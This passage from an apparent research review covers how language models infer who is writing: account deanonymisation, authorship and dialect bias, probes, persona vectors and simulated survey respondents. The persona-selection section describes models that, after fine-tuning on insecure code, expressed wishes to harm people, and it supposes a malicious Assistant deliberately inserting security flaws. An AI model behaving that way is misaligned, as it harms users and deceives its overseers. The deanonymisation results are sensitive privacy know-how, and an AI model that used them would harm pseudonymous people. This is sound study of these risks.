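Later systems have scored about as well or slightly better. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 system that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. The texts and attributes differ, so these figures don't measure progress since GPT-4.

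### Linking accounts and naming their owners

Lermen's team tested whether language models could match a person to an account. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had publicly linked them to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The system had to find each person's account among about 89,000, or decline to guess.

The two measures of success are *recall*, the share of people whose account the system finds, and *precision*, the share of its guesses that are right. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method that compared lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. In a separate analysis in the same paper, which varied the number of candidates, recall was 33.0% for the full pool of 89,000.

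The 99% assumes that everyone has an account to find. If some people don't, the system can also go wrong by linking them to a stranger. Lermen and colleagues give the formula

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,T}{\pi\,T+\pi\,M+(1-\pi)\,F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people who have a matching account, $T$ is the share of those people whom the system links correctly, $M$ is the share whom it links to the wrong account, and $F$ is the share of people without a match whom it links to somebody anyway. Suppose that $T$ is 50%, $M$ is 0.5% and $F$ is 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 99%. If one person in 100 does, it is 33%.

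A system can make up for this by guessing only when it is very confident. In a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimate that theirs could still find at least 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one in 10,000 users had a match. This estimate is weaker than it looks. By the formula, it allows about one false link per million people without a match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such people, so the estimate must rest on finding no false links among them. They could also have found none if the true rate were 0.06%, in which case precision would be about 1.5%. The researchers warn that their results vary a lot when matches are rare.

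The researchers also tested whether models with web access could name people. Given edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users, the system named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. It also proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. The researchers judged nine of these to be correct, but had no answer key to check them against. Both results depended partly on web search, so they don't show how much the model could infer from the text alone.

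People who once linked their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Hacker News and Reddit are also probably in the models' training data, although Lermen and colleagues suspect LinkedIn isn't. Letting the model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, which suggests it wasn't relying on memory alone.

The system mainly used what people wrote about, not how they wrote. The researchers split each Reddit user's comments on films into two profiles and kept only the films and opinions. At 90% precision, the system linked 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. The Golf owner would be easier to link by his car, its fault and the garage's quote than by his punctuation.

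### Recognising an author's style

Researchers studying authorship attribution usually try to set content aside. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) gave models a text and samples from 10 or 20 candidate authors, then asked which candidate wrote it. They used emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and old blog posts. Some prompts only described the task, while others told the model to ignore the topic and listed features to look at, such as punctuation, rare words, sarcasm and misspellings.

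| Method | Blogs, 10 authors | Blogs, 20 authors | Emails, 10 authors | Emails, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Word frequencies | 20.0% | 5.0% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| BERT, an earlier language model | 50.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, task description only | 36.7% | 35.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, list of style features | 86.7% | 62.5% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

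With 10 candidates, each score comes from only 30 texts, so 86.7% means 26 correct answers, and the true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 95%. Even so, the list of features clearly helped with the blogs.

The errors show that a model can mistake topic for style. In a related test, GPT-4 was asked whether two film reviews were by the same person. With only a description of the task, it said no, explaining that one was about a teen comedy and the other about a horror film. With the list of features, it noticed that both had a chatty tone and frequent asides, and answered correctly. Topic can also make a model look better at recognising style than it is. With only the task description, GPT-4 did much better on emails than on blogs, perhaps because people at work keep writing about the same projects and colleagues.

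Huang and colleagues made sure that no text appeared twice, but both collections had been public for years before GPT-4, so it could have been trained on the texts with their authors' names attached. A stricter test would use recent texts by little-known authors, with several authors writing on each topic and each author writing on several topics.

Lermen and colleagues ran a much larger test. They split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile for each user, at least a year apart, and had a system match the two profiles among 10,000 candidates. It matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. However, the system worked mainly from summaries of what people had said, so the result is better evidence that people keep disclosing the same facts about themselves than that a model can recognise their style.

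### Personality

Personality is harder to test because nobody can look up the right answer. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (Gjurković, 2025) takes its labels from Reddit users who posted their own personality test results. The dataset has 17 million comments by more than 10,000 users, some of whom also gave their age, sex or location. Gjurković trained classifiers on the comments instead of prompting a language model, so the results show how much a text reveals about its writer, not what a pretrained model has learned to detect.

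The classifiers' predictions of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) correlated at 0.2 to 0.4 with the users' scores, which accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation between people. Extraversion was the easiest to predict. By comparison, the correlation for age was up to 0.7, and the classifiers identified sex with over 90% accuracy.

Poor labels explain some of this gap. The users had taken different questionnaires, and people who post their results online may not be typical. Random error in the scores lowers a correlation by the square root of their reliability:

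$$r_{\text{measured}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If half the variation in the scores were noise, a measured 0.4 would mean a true correlation of 0.57, still lower than the best result for age.

A classifier can also mistake demographic signals for personality. Younger people often use more slang and shorter sentences, which a classifier may treat as signs of impulsiveness. Gjurković therefore argues that personality models need access to age and sex during training. Personality can likewise be confused with sex, since his sex classifier's errors were related to the users' personality traits. A model that seems to detect conscientiousness may be detecting age, unless the researchers compare people of the same age.

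### Judgements that change with the speaker's dialect

In the tests above, researchers asked the model about the writer or trained a classifier to tell who wrote the text. A model can also treat people differently because of how they write, even when nobody has asked it who they are.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted an old experiment in which listeners judge a speaker from recordings in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, as well as unpaired tweets in each dialect. They put each tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability of adjectives that could come next. For an adjective $x$ and a pair of tweets $t_a$ (African American English) and $t_s$ (standard),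 the comparison is

$$\ln\frac{p(x\mid t_a)}{p(x\mid t_s)}$$

averaged over the pairs. A positive value means that the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English.

Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English were "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans had chosen the same three for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. For murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English speakers and 22.8% of the standard English speakers. Tests with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing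 couldn't explain the results.

This experiment measures which traits, such as laziness, a model associates with a dialect. It doesn't test whether the model is right about the person who wrote a tweet, because there is no way to look up whether that person is lazy. Pretraining strengthens these associations if they help the model predict what people write about speakers of the dialect, whether or not it is true.

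Several later studies found the same bias in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, with yes-or-no questions about matching texts in the two dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the texts in African American English professional, by 77 percentage points on average. Sixteen also rated the writers as less intelligent, by an average of 18 points across all 19 models, even though a text can sound informal without implying anything about its writer's abilities. The study used only 35 pairs of texts. Törnberg made them by systematically adding dialect features, which may have exaggerated the effect, since Hofmann's team found stronger stereotypes when a text had more such features.

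When Törnberg tested names, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more employable than people with typically white names, but they rated writers of African American English as less employable. He suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice.

The size of the effect depends on whether a model rates texts separately or side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The differences in ratings were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, and generally larger when a model saw both versions at once, as it might when ranking job applicants.

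Researchers disagree about what happens when a prompt mentions race or dialect openly. Hofmann and colleagues found that models' open statements about African Americans were much more favourable than their hidden associations, and entirely positive in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often increased the bias, especially in side-by-side comparisons. The difference between naming a dialect and naming a group of people could explain some of the disagreement. But *Aligning to What?* (2025) also asked about African Americans directly and found unfavourable associations in every model it tested, so Hofmann's result may not hold for all models.

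Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added two Nigerian varieties and asked ten models about people as tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst. Each variety had its own set of stereotypes. Nigerian Standard English, the variety of formal education, did better than standard American English when the models assessed tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. The models therefore seem to distinguish between these varieties, not just penalise unfamiliar English. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and although two native speakers checked them, they may be closer to a model's imitation of Nigerian English than to what Nigerians write.

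### How much of this comes from pretraining

Most of these tests used post-trained models, so their results alone don't show what next-token pretraining contributed. The models probably learned a clue like the hook turn in pretraining, because fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning on maths problems would teach them little about Melbourne's traffic rules, but this is an inference and hasn't been measured by these tests.

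The dialect experiments provide more direct evidence, because GPT-2 showed the bias without any post-training. RoBERTa and T5 showed it too, although they learned by filling in missing text instead of predicting the next token. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. The average strength of the hidden stereotypes was 0.153 in GPT-3 and 0.187 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The open stereotypes became much more favourable, rising from 0.221 to 1.047 on a scale from −2 to 2. With only nine prompts per model, the comparison could have missed a moderate change in the hidden stereotypes, but they were clearly already there after pretraining.

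Post-training may add its own bias. Developers often score possible replies with a *reward model* and train the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models generally gave higher scores to replies in standard English, even when the user had written in African American English. Training with such scores could make a model less likely to reply in a dialect that it learned to continue during pretraining.

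*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is hard to interpret as evidence against speaker inference. After text in African American English, all six models it tested had a lower perplexity on a standard English continuation than on one in African American English, which the paper describes as a failure to adapt. At least one of the six, DeepSeek-R1, is a post-trained model, so its predictions may not reflect pretraining alone. Standard spelling is also easier to predict whoever is writing, since a word like "because" has one standard form and several informal ones. A better test of speaker inference is whether the African American English continuation is more probable after text in that dialect than after standard text. A model could pass that test and still have a lower perplexity on the standard version.

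Attribute inference and authorship attribution need the same comparison between a base model and its post-trained version. A base model may not answer a direct question about the writer, and Huang's results show that a better prompt can raise even GPT-4 Turbo's score by 50 points. A base model could therefore score low because of the test's format. Hofmann's method avoids much of this problem because it has the model complete an unfinished sentence about the writer, which is the kind of task pretraining prepares it for.

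## Finding speaker information inside the model and changing it

A model may infer who wrote a text without revealing it when asked. Researchers can look for this information in the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing the text. Andreas's probe and the sentiment neuron were early examples in small networks, and researchers now do the same with large language models.

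### Probing and steering

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the Golf owner as British. She collects posts by people whose nationality she knows, runs the model on each post and records its activations at one position. She would probably use the *residual stream*, the list of numbers at each position to which every layer adds its output. She then trains a linear probe, which multiplies the activations $h$ by a list of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and turns the result into a probability:

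$$p(\text{British}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Next, she tests the probe on new posts, preferably about different topics. If the British posts she trained it on were mostly about cars and the American ones mostly about baseball, the probe could score well just by detecting posts about cars. If it also works on posts about recipes, it is more likely to be detecting the writer's nationality.

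Even then, the model may not use what the probe finds. The activations also contain the clues themselves, such as the pound sign, and the probe may have learned from its labels to combine clues that the model never combines. The last step is therefore *steering*. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction $w$ to the activations and lets the model continue the text:

$$h\leftarrow h+c\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

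If a positive $c$ produces prices in pounds and spellings like "colour", and a negative $c$ produces dollars and "color", the direction affects the output as predicted.

Steering can mislead too. A large enough push in almost any direction changes the output, so researchers need to compare its effect with that of random directions and check that the text still makes sense. A push can also produce activations that no real text would, and the later layers then respond to a direction they may not rely on in ordinary use.

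### A chatbot's guesses about its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to Meta's chatbot Llama 2 Chat 13B. They had no real conversations with labelled users, so they used two language models to write 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status.

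They trained two kinds of probe. The *reading probes* used the activations at the last token of an unfinished sentence added after the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is". The *control probes* used the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers.

For each attribute, the steering test used 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, with opposite settings such as male and female, and GPT-4 had to match the answers to the settings. Random matching would succeed about half the time.

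| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but steering with them succeeded on only 105 of the 120 questions, compared with 117 for the control probes. The best direction for detecting an attribute is therefore not always the best one for changing the answer. Some changes were hard to foresee. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

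The probes also detected information that the chatbot wouldn't state. When the researchers asked it for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations.

The accuracies in the table may overstate how well the probes work on real users, because the probes could have learned how a language model imagines a woman or a poor person talks. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the gender probes on 3,044 Reddit users from a dataset by Gjurković and colleagues, using five comments from each user. Averaged over the two sexes, the reading probe was 85% accurate and the control probe 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is reasonable evidence that the reading probe detects something about real people.

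Their test with 19 volunteers is much weaker. The volunteers chatted while a dashboard showed the probes' predictions, which were right 78% of the time after six turns, averaged over age, gender and education. But every volunteer had a degree, and probably all of them were between 18 and 64, which counted as a single age group, "adult". A program that always answered "adult", "college" and "female" would have averaged about 86%, since 11 of the 19 were women.

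Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, also criticise the conversations used to train the dashboard's probes. The imaginary users revealed their attributes mostly through stereotypes, so nobody can tell what the chatbot would infer without stereotypes. To separate stereotypes from other evidence, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes only on introductions, some of which stated the user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status outright. They then tested the probes on conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

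The probes reached 100% accuracy on the introductions, but this means little because they only had to detect words like "16-year-old". In the later conversations, when users who hadn't introduced themselves mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group, such as beer with men, all three models' activations shifted towards that group, especially for gender and race. The probes had never trained on those topics, so they could not have learned the stereotypes themselves. The stereotype sometimes overrode what the user had said. For example, one user introduced himself as male and then discussed clothing design, and Gemma treated him as a woman. Steering the activations along the probe's direction moved the models back towards the stated identity.

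Models also differed in how long information from an introduction stayed detectable. After six more rounds on neutral topics, the probes still identified every attribute over 90% of the time in Llama, but in OLMo they identified age only 67% of the time.

Both studies make it likely that chatbots represent some facts about their users and that these affect the answers. Neither tested a base model.

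### Truthfulness as a trait of the speaker

Speakers also differ in reliability. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model learns to tell truth from falsehood by grouping speakers. Reliable sources tend to agree with one another and write in similar ways, so the model can represent them as a single truthful *persona*. It can then infer from a question which persona is likely to answer.

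This predicts that a probe should detect whether an answer will be true before the model starts writing it. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a version of Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A probe that used only the activations on the question did better than chance, but its accuracy reached only about 70%. In a related test, about 61% of Alpaca's answers were false, so always predicting a false answer would have been right nearly as often.

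The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on other, factually unrelated ones. They also fine-tuned it on false answers, and on ordinary trivia as a control.

| Training | True answers on TruthfulQA, human judges | True answers on a second set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
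| Trivia questions | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model anything about climate, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training switched the model to a more truthful persona. But they point out that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, and a model could improve just by learning to say it. On the second set, which they added to guard against such shortcuts, the gain from training on true answers was only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 11. The loss from training on false answers was much larger. There is therefore stronger evidence that the model learned a general habit of repeating misconceptions than that it learned a general habit of telling the truth.

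To connect this behaviour with the training text, the researchers trained a small transformer on equations attributed to artificial speakers. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they randomly chose one as the true meaning. In one corpus, two speakers nearly always used the true meaning for every operator and two nearly always used the false one. In the other corpus, each speaker was truthful about different operators, so no speaker was reliable overall.

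Probes predicted truthful answers on new operators better when the corpus had consistently truthful speakers. In a second experiment, the network received new speakers' answers on three operators and had to predict their answers on a fourth. When the corpus contained a group of truthful speakers, the network predicted truthful answers for speakers who had been truthful on all three. Without such a group, its predictions showed no clear pattern.

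The network also seemed to compute both answers before selecting one. Just before the network answered, one probe could recover the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases, even for untruthful speakers, and another could recover the false answer in 79% to 96%. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were correct in at most 48% of cases. If large models work in the same way, fine-tuning only has to change which answer they select.

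A rival explanation is that models represent truth directly, whoever is speaking. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the truth of a statement from a model's activations without any labels. Their arithmetic experiment can't rule this out for real text, because they chose at random which meanings counted as true, so the true meanings differed from the false ones only in who used them. Real facts also have to be consistent with one another, so a model might learn to recognise truth because true statements are easier to predict together. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that, outside their experiment, true and false answers may not be equally easy to model.

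A better test would use true statements by unreliable speakers and false statements by reliable ones. The model's activations should depend on whether the statement is true if the model represents truth directly, and on whether the speaker is reliable if it represents a persona. Both explanations could be partly right.

### Character traits from the first days of pretraining

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or flattery. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A researcher has the model write some responses that show the trait and some that show its opposite, and subtracts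 the average activations:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

Adding $v$ to the activations during generation strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations point along $v$.

The original method used chatbots. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues adapted it to base models in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which let them test what models learn in pretraining. They used 17 copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, saved at different points in its training. Because a base model doesn't follow instructions, they gave it a description of a character called Alex, who might intend to cause harm, and had it continue a story about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. Another language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only coherent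 ones that showed the right trait.

Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining (roughly 13 billion tokens). They may exist earlier, but the method only works once the model writes coherent text. The traits developed at different rates. The vector for "evil" reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining. In one test on a base model, adding the evil vector raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 on a 0–100 scale. The effect was clear, but most continuations were still far from evil.

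The researchers then used vectors from the base model to steer its post-trained versions. Even the early vectors worked, although their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. (A value of 1 means the same direction, and two random directions would have a value near 0.) Fine-tuning on examples weakened the steering effect only for rudeness, while preference training weakened it for evil and flattery. Reinforcement learning had little further effect.

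This is the strongest evidence here that pretraining supplies the traits that post-training adjusts, because it comes from following a single model through every stage. The results were similar on Apertus-8B, except that vectors for evil from before the model had processed 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version. The study covers only four traits, and the vectors come from text that the models wrote about a fictional character named Alex. It doesn't test whether the same vectors respond to malice or flattery in text by real people, or whether base models have similar vectors for age and nationality.

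*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) compares base and chat versions by removing parts of the network to bring out a persona. With the most effective method, the score for wealth-seeking was 66.0% in the base version of Llama 2 13B and 70.5% in the chat version. The persona was already separable before post-training, though one trait in one model is weak evidence.

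### Where the assistant sits among the characters

In a chatbot conversation, one of the speakers is the assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined how models represent this speaker compared with others. The researchers instructed three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, from consultants and comedians to ghosts and swarms. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five instructions, giving 1,200 responses per role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

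The main direction was almost the same in all three models. It ran from evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end to bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. The models' default assistant was very close to the professional end, but it was nearer the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues defined the *assistant axis* as the assistant's average activations minus the average for all the roles.

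They then steered the models along it while asking them to play roles such as economist and debugger. Qwen normally still described itself as a language model when it played an economist. When steered away from the assistant, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. When steered very strongly, models often wrote mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made them less likely to comply with prompts that used a role to obtain harmful answers.

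Ordinary conversations can have a similar effect. In simulated chats, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position. One would expect this if the model keeps inferring from the text who is speaking on its own side of the conversation.

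Lu and colleagues ran two tests on base models. In the first, they fed responses from the chat version of Gemma to its base version and found nearly identical main directions in the two models. This shows that the base model distinguishes between the roles when it processes text about them, but the chat model had written all the text.

The second test is more informative about what the axis represents before post-training. The researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the chat models' axis while the base models completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, they wrote as therapists and consultants more often and as speakers with a religious purpose less often, so the base models seem to have already represented helpful professionals along this direction. Lu and colleagues think post-training later added other associations,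 such as being an AI.

### Is the assistant a selected character?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turn these findings into a general account in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, so users mainly interact with that character. The authors work at Anthropic, which sells the Claude chatbots, and say that others proposed the idea earlier.

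A strong version of this account treats fine-tuning as more evidence about the speaker, $s$. For a request $x$ and the answer $y$ in the training data, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(s\mid x,y)\propto p(s\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,s)$$

Suppose a model initially gives a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious Assistant would deliberately put a security flaw in half of its answers, while an honest one would do so by mistake in 1% of them. The chance that the Assistant is malicious then rises to 34% after one flawed answer and 96% after two. If the user had asked for the flaw, both kinds of Assistant would probably supply it, and the chance would stay near 1%.

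Models trained to give insecure code in answer to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. When the requests instead asked for insecure code, training on the same answers did not have this broad effect. That comparison supports the persona account well, because a model that had simply learned bad behaviour from the code should have changed in both cases. Marks and colleagues also cite research on GPT-4o that found a feature that strongly controlled this effect and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

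Another way to test the account is to change the pretraining text and see whether the assistant changes. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which the assistant behaved better after descriptions of well-behaved AI systems were added to the text, and worse after descriptions of badly behaved ones were added. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related method that aims to give a model a persona with particular values from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training, so comparing base models alone can miss an effect of pretraining.

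The opposing view is that reinforcement learning builds something new. It can in principle, since networks that started with random parameters have learned to play chess at a superhuman level without any human games. Marks and colleagues reply that post-training usually rewards things a helpful person might write, so adapting a character the model already knows is easier than developing a new way of pursuing goals. The evidence they cite on new abilities is mixed. Language models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, but small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire skills that their base versions lacked.

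On an intermediate view, post-training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to whichever one keeps the user talking. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it, so understanding the Assistant would not be enough to predict the system's behavior.

The simplest persona account does not easily explain one difference between a base model and its post-trained version. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a coin flip decides whether a user gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem or a request to help poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the *user's* text. It produced the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model consistently favoured the tasks that Claude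 prefers, while its base model usually gave each outcome about a 50% chance.

If post-training had changed only the Assistant's character, the coin should still have been fair, because the Assistant wasn't speaking. One interpretation is that the model has preferences that go beyond the character. A less dramatic one is that its post-training conversations rarely led to such tasks, so it learned to expect conversations without them. Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which view is correct.

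They expect post-training to be more able to create new behaviour as developers scale it up. Their impression is that the persona account predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they give no measurements. The persona vector experiment doesn't settle the question either, because the instruction-following versions of Olmo 3 had very little reinforcement learning compared with their pretraining. Repeating it on a model like Composer 1.5, whose developer reports using more compute for post-training than for pretraining, would be a much harder test of the persona account.

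## Testing whether a model can write as a given kind of person

To predict the next token well, a model has to infer what kind of person is writing and what that kind of person would write next. Tests of author recognition measure only the first ability. To test the second, researchers describe a person, have the model answer questions as that person, and compare its answers with those of real people who fit the description. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might infer that the Golf owner is British but fail to predict how British car owners divide over whether dealers are worth the money.

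### Comparing two sets of answers

People who fit the same description disagree, so researchers compare distributions of answers. For example, they could survey car owners on whether independent garages do as good a job as dealers, have a model answer the same question 100 times as a car owner, and compare the two distributions.

| Answer | Real car owners | Simulated car owners |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly disagree | 10% | 0% |
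| 2, disagree | 20% | 10% |
| 3, neither | 40% | 80% |
| 4, agree | 20% | 10% |
| 5, strongly agree | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.10 | 0.45 |

The averages match exactly, but the *spread within the group*, measured here by the standard deviation, is less than half what it should be. Two other measures pick this up. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the real and simulated shares for answer $i$, the *total variation distance* is

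$$\text{TVD}=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

which is 0.40 in this case, meaning that 40% of the simulated answers would have to change. The *Wasserstein distance* also counts how far they would have to move along the scale. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of people who chose answer $k$ or lower, it is

$$W=\sum_k|P_k-Q_k|$$

or 0.60 steps per answer. A program that gave all five answers the same probability would get 0.20 and 0.40. It would beat the model on both measures while knowing nothing about car owners, which is why good studies report this baseline.

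Researchers also correlate the average answers of simulated groups with those of the real groups. This shows whether the model puts the groups in the right order, but not whether the differences between them are the right size. If three real groups average 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 and the simulated ones average 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect even though the simulated differences are five times as large as the real ones.

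### Simulated American voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made this kind of test popular. They turned the survey answers of real Americans into short first-person descriptions covering race, sex, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and so on. They then had GPT-3, a base model, complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". Internet users aren't a representative sample of voters, so the researchers took the mix of descriptions $b$ from the survey and only the votes from the model:

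$$p(\text{vote})=\sum_b p_{\text{survey}}(b)\,p_{\text{model}}(\text{vote}\mid b)$$

This corrects for having too many writers of one kind in the corpus, provided that the model knows how each kind of person votes.

| Election | Republican share, survey | Republican share, GPT-3 | Individual votes that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

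The 2020 result is interesting because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, but the error in the overall share was also largest that year. The task was fairly easy because the descriptions included the person's party. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in all three elections, but only 59%, 62% and 53% of independents who leaned to neither party, where guessing at random between two candidates would match about 50%.

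GPT-3 and real people each listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and readers guessed the writer's own party from each list. They guessed correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, both above the 33% expected by chance.

### The opinions a model gives by default

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested how models answer when the prompt doesn't describe a speaker. They put 1,498 questions from the pollster Pew Research to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. To score each match, they divided the Wasserstein distance by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1, so 1 is a perfect match. The score is lenient, since the simulated car owners above would get 0.85.

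All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. The base models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's post-trained models leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table compares one base model with one post-trained model.

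| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The post-trained model in this study was a worse match for every group in the table, including the very liberal. The main reason seems to be that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, which no real group does. People often cite the study as showing that post-training made models liberal, but the match was only less bad for some groups than for others.

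Describing a group to the model helped only a little. Santurkar and colleagues tried three kinds of description for each of 22 groups and counted whichever worked best on each question, which favours the models. Most models improved, but by a similar amount for every group, so they still matched the same groups worse than others.

A 2024 critique by Bisbee and colleagues made many social scientists more cautious. It compared ChatGPT's answers with those of 7,530 survey respondents who had rated their feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100. ChatGPT's averages were close, but 48% of the estimated links between personal traits and feelings differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those were in the opposite direction. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) summarises the critique as showing that simulated answers can misrepresent how opinion varies in a population and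 its subgroups.

Too little spread in a model's answers can also mislead researchers about how many people to survey. On one measure of political hostility, the standard deviation was 31.4 points among people and 16.1 in ChatGPT's answers, while the effect of interest was 7.8 points among people and 12.5 in ChatGPT's answers. The sample a study needs grows with the square of the standard deviation divided by the effect, so a researcher who planned a survey using ChatGPT's answers would recruit about a tenth of the people they needed.

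### Base and post-trained models compared

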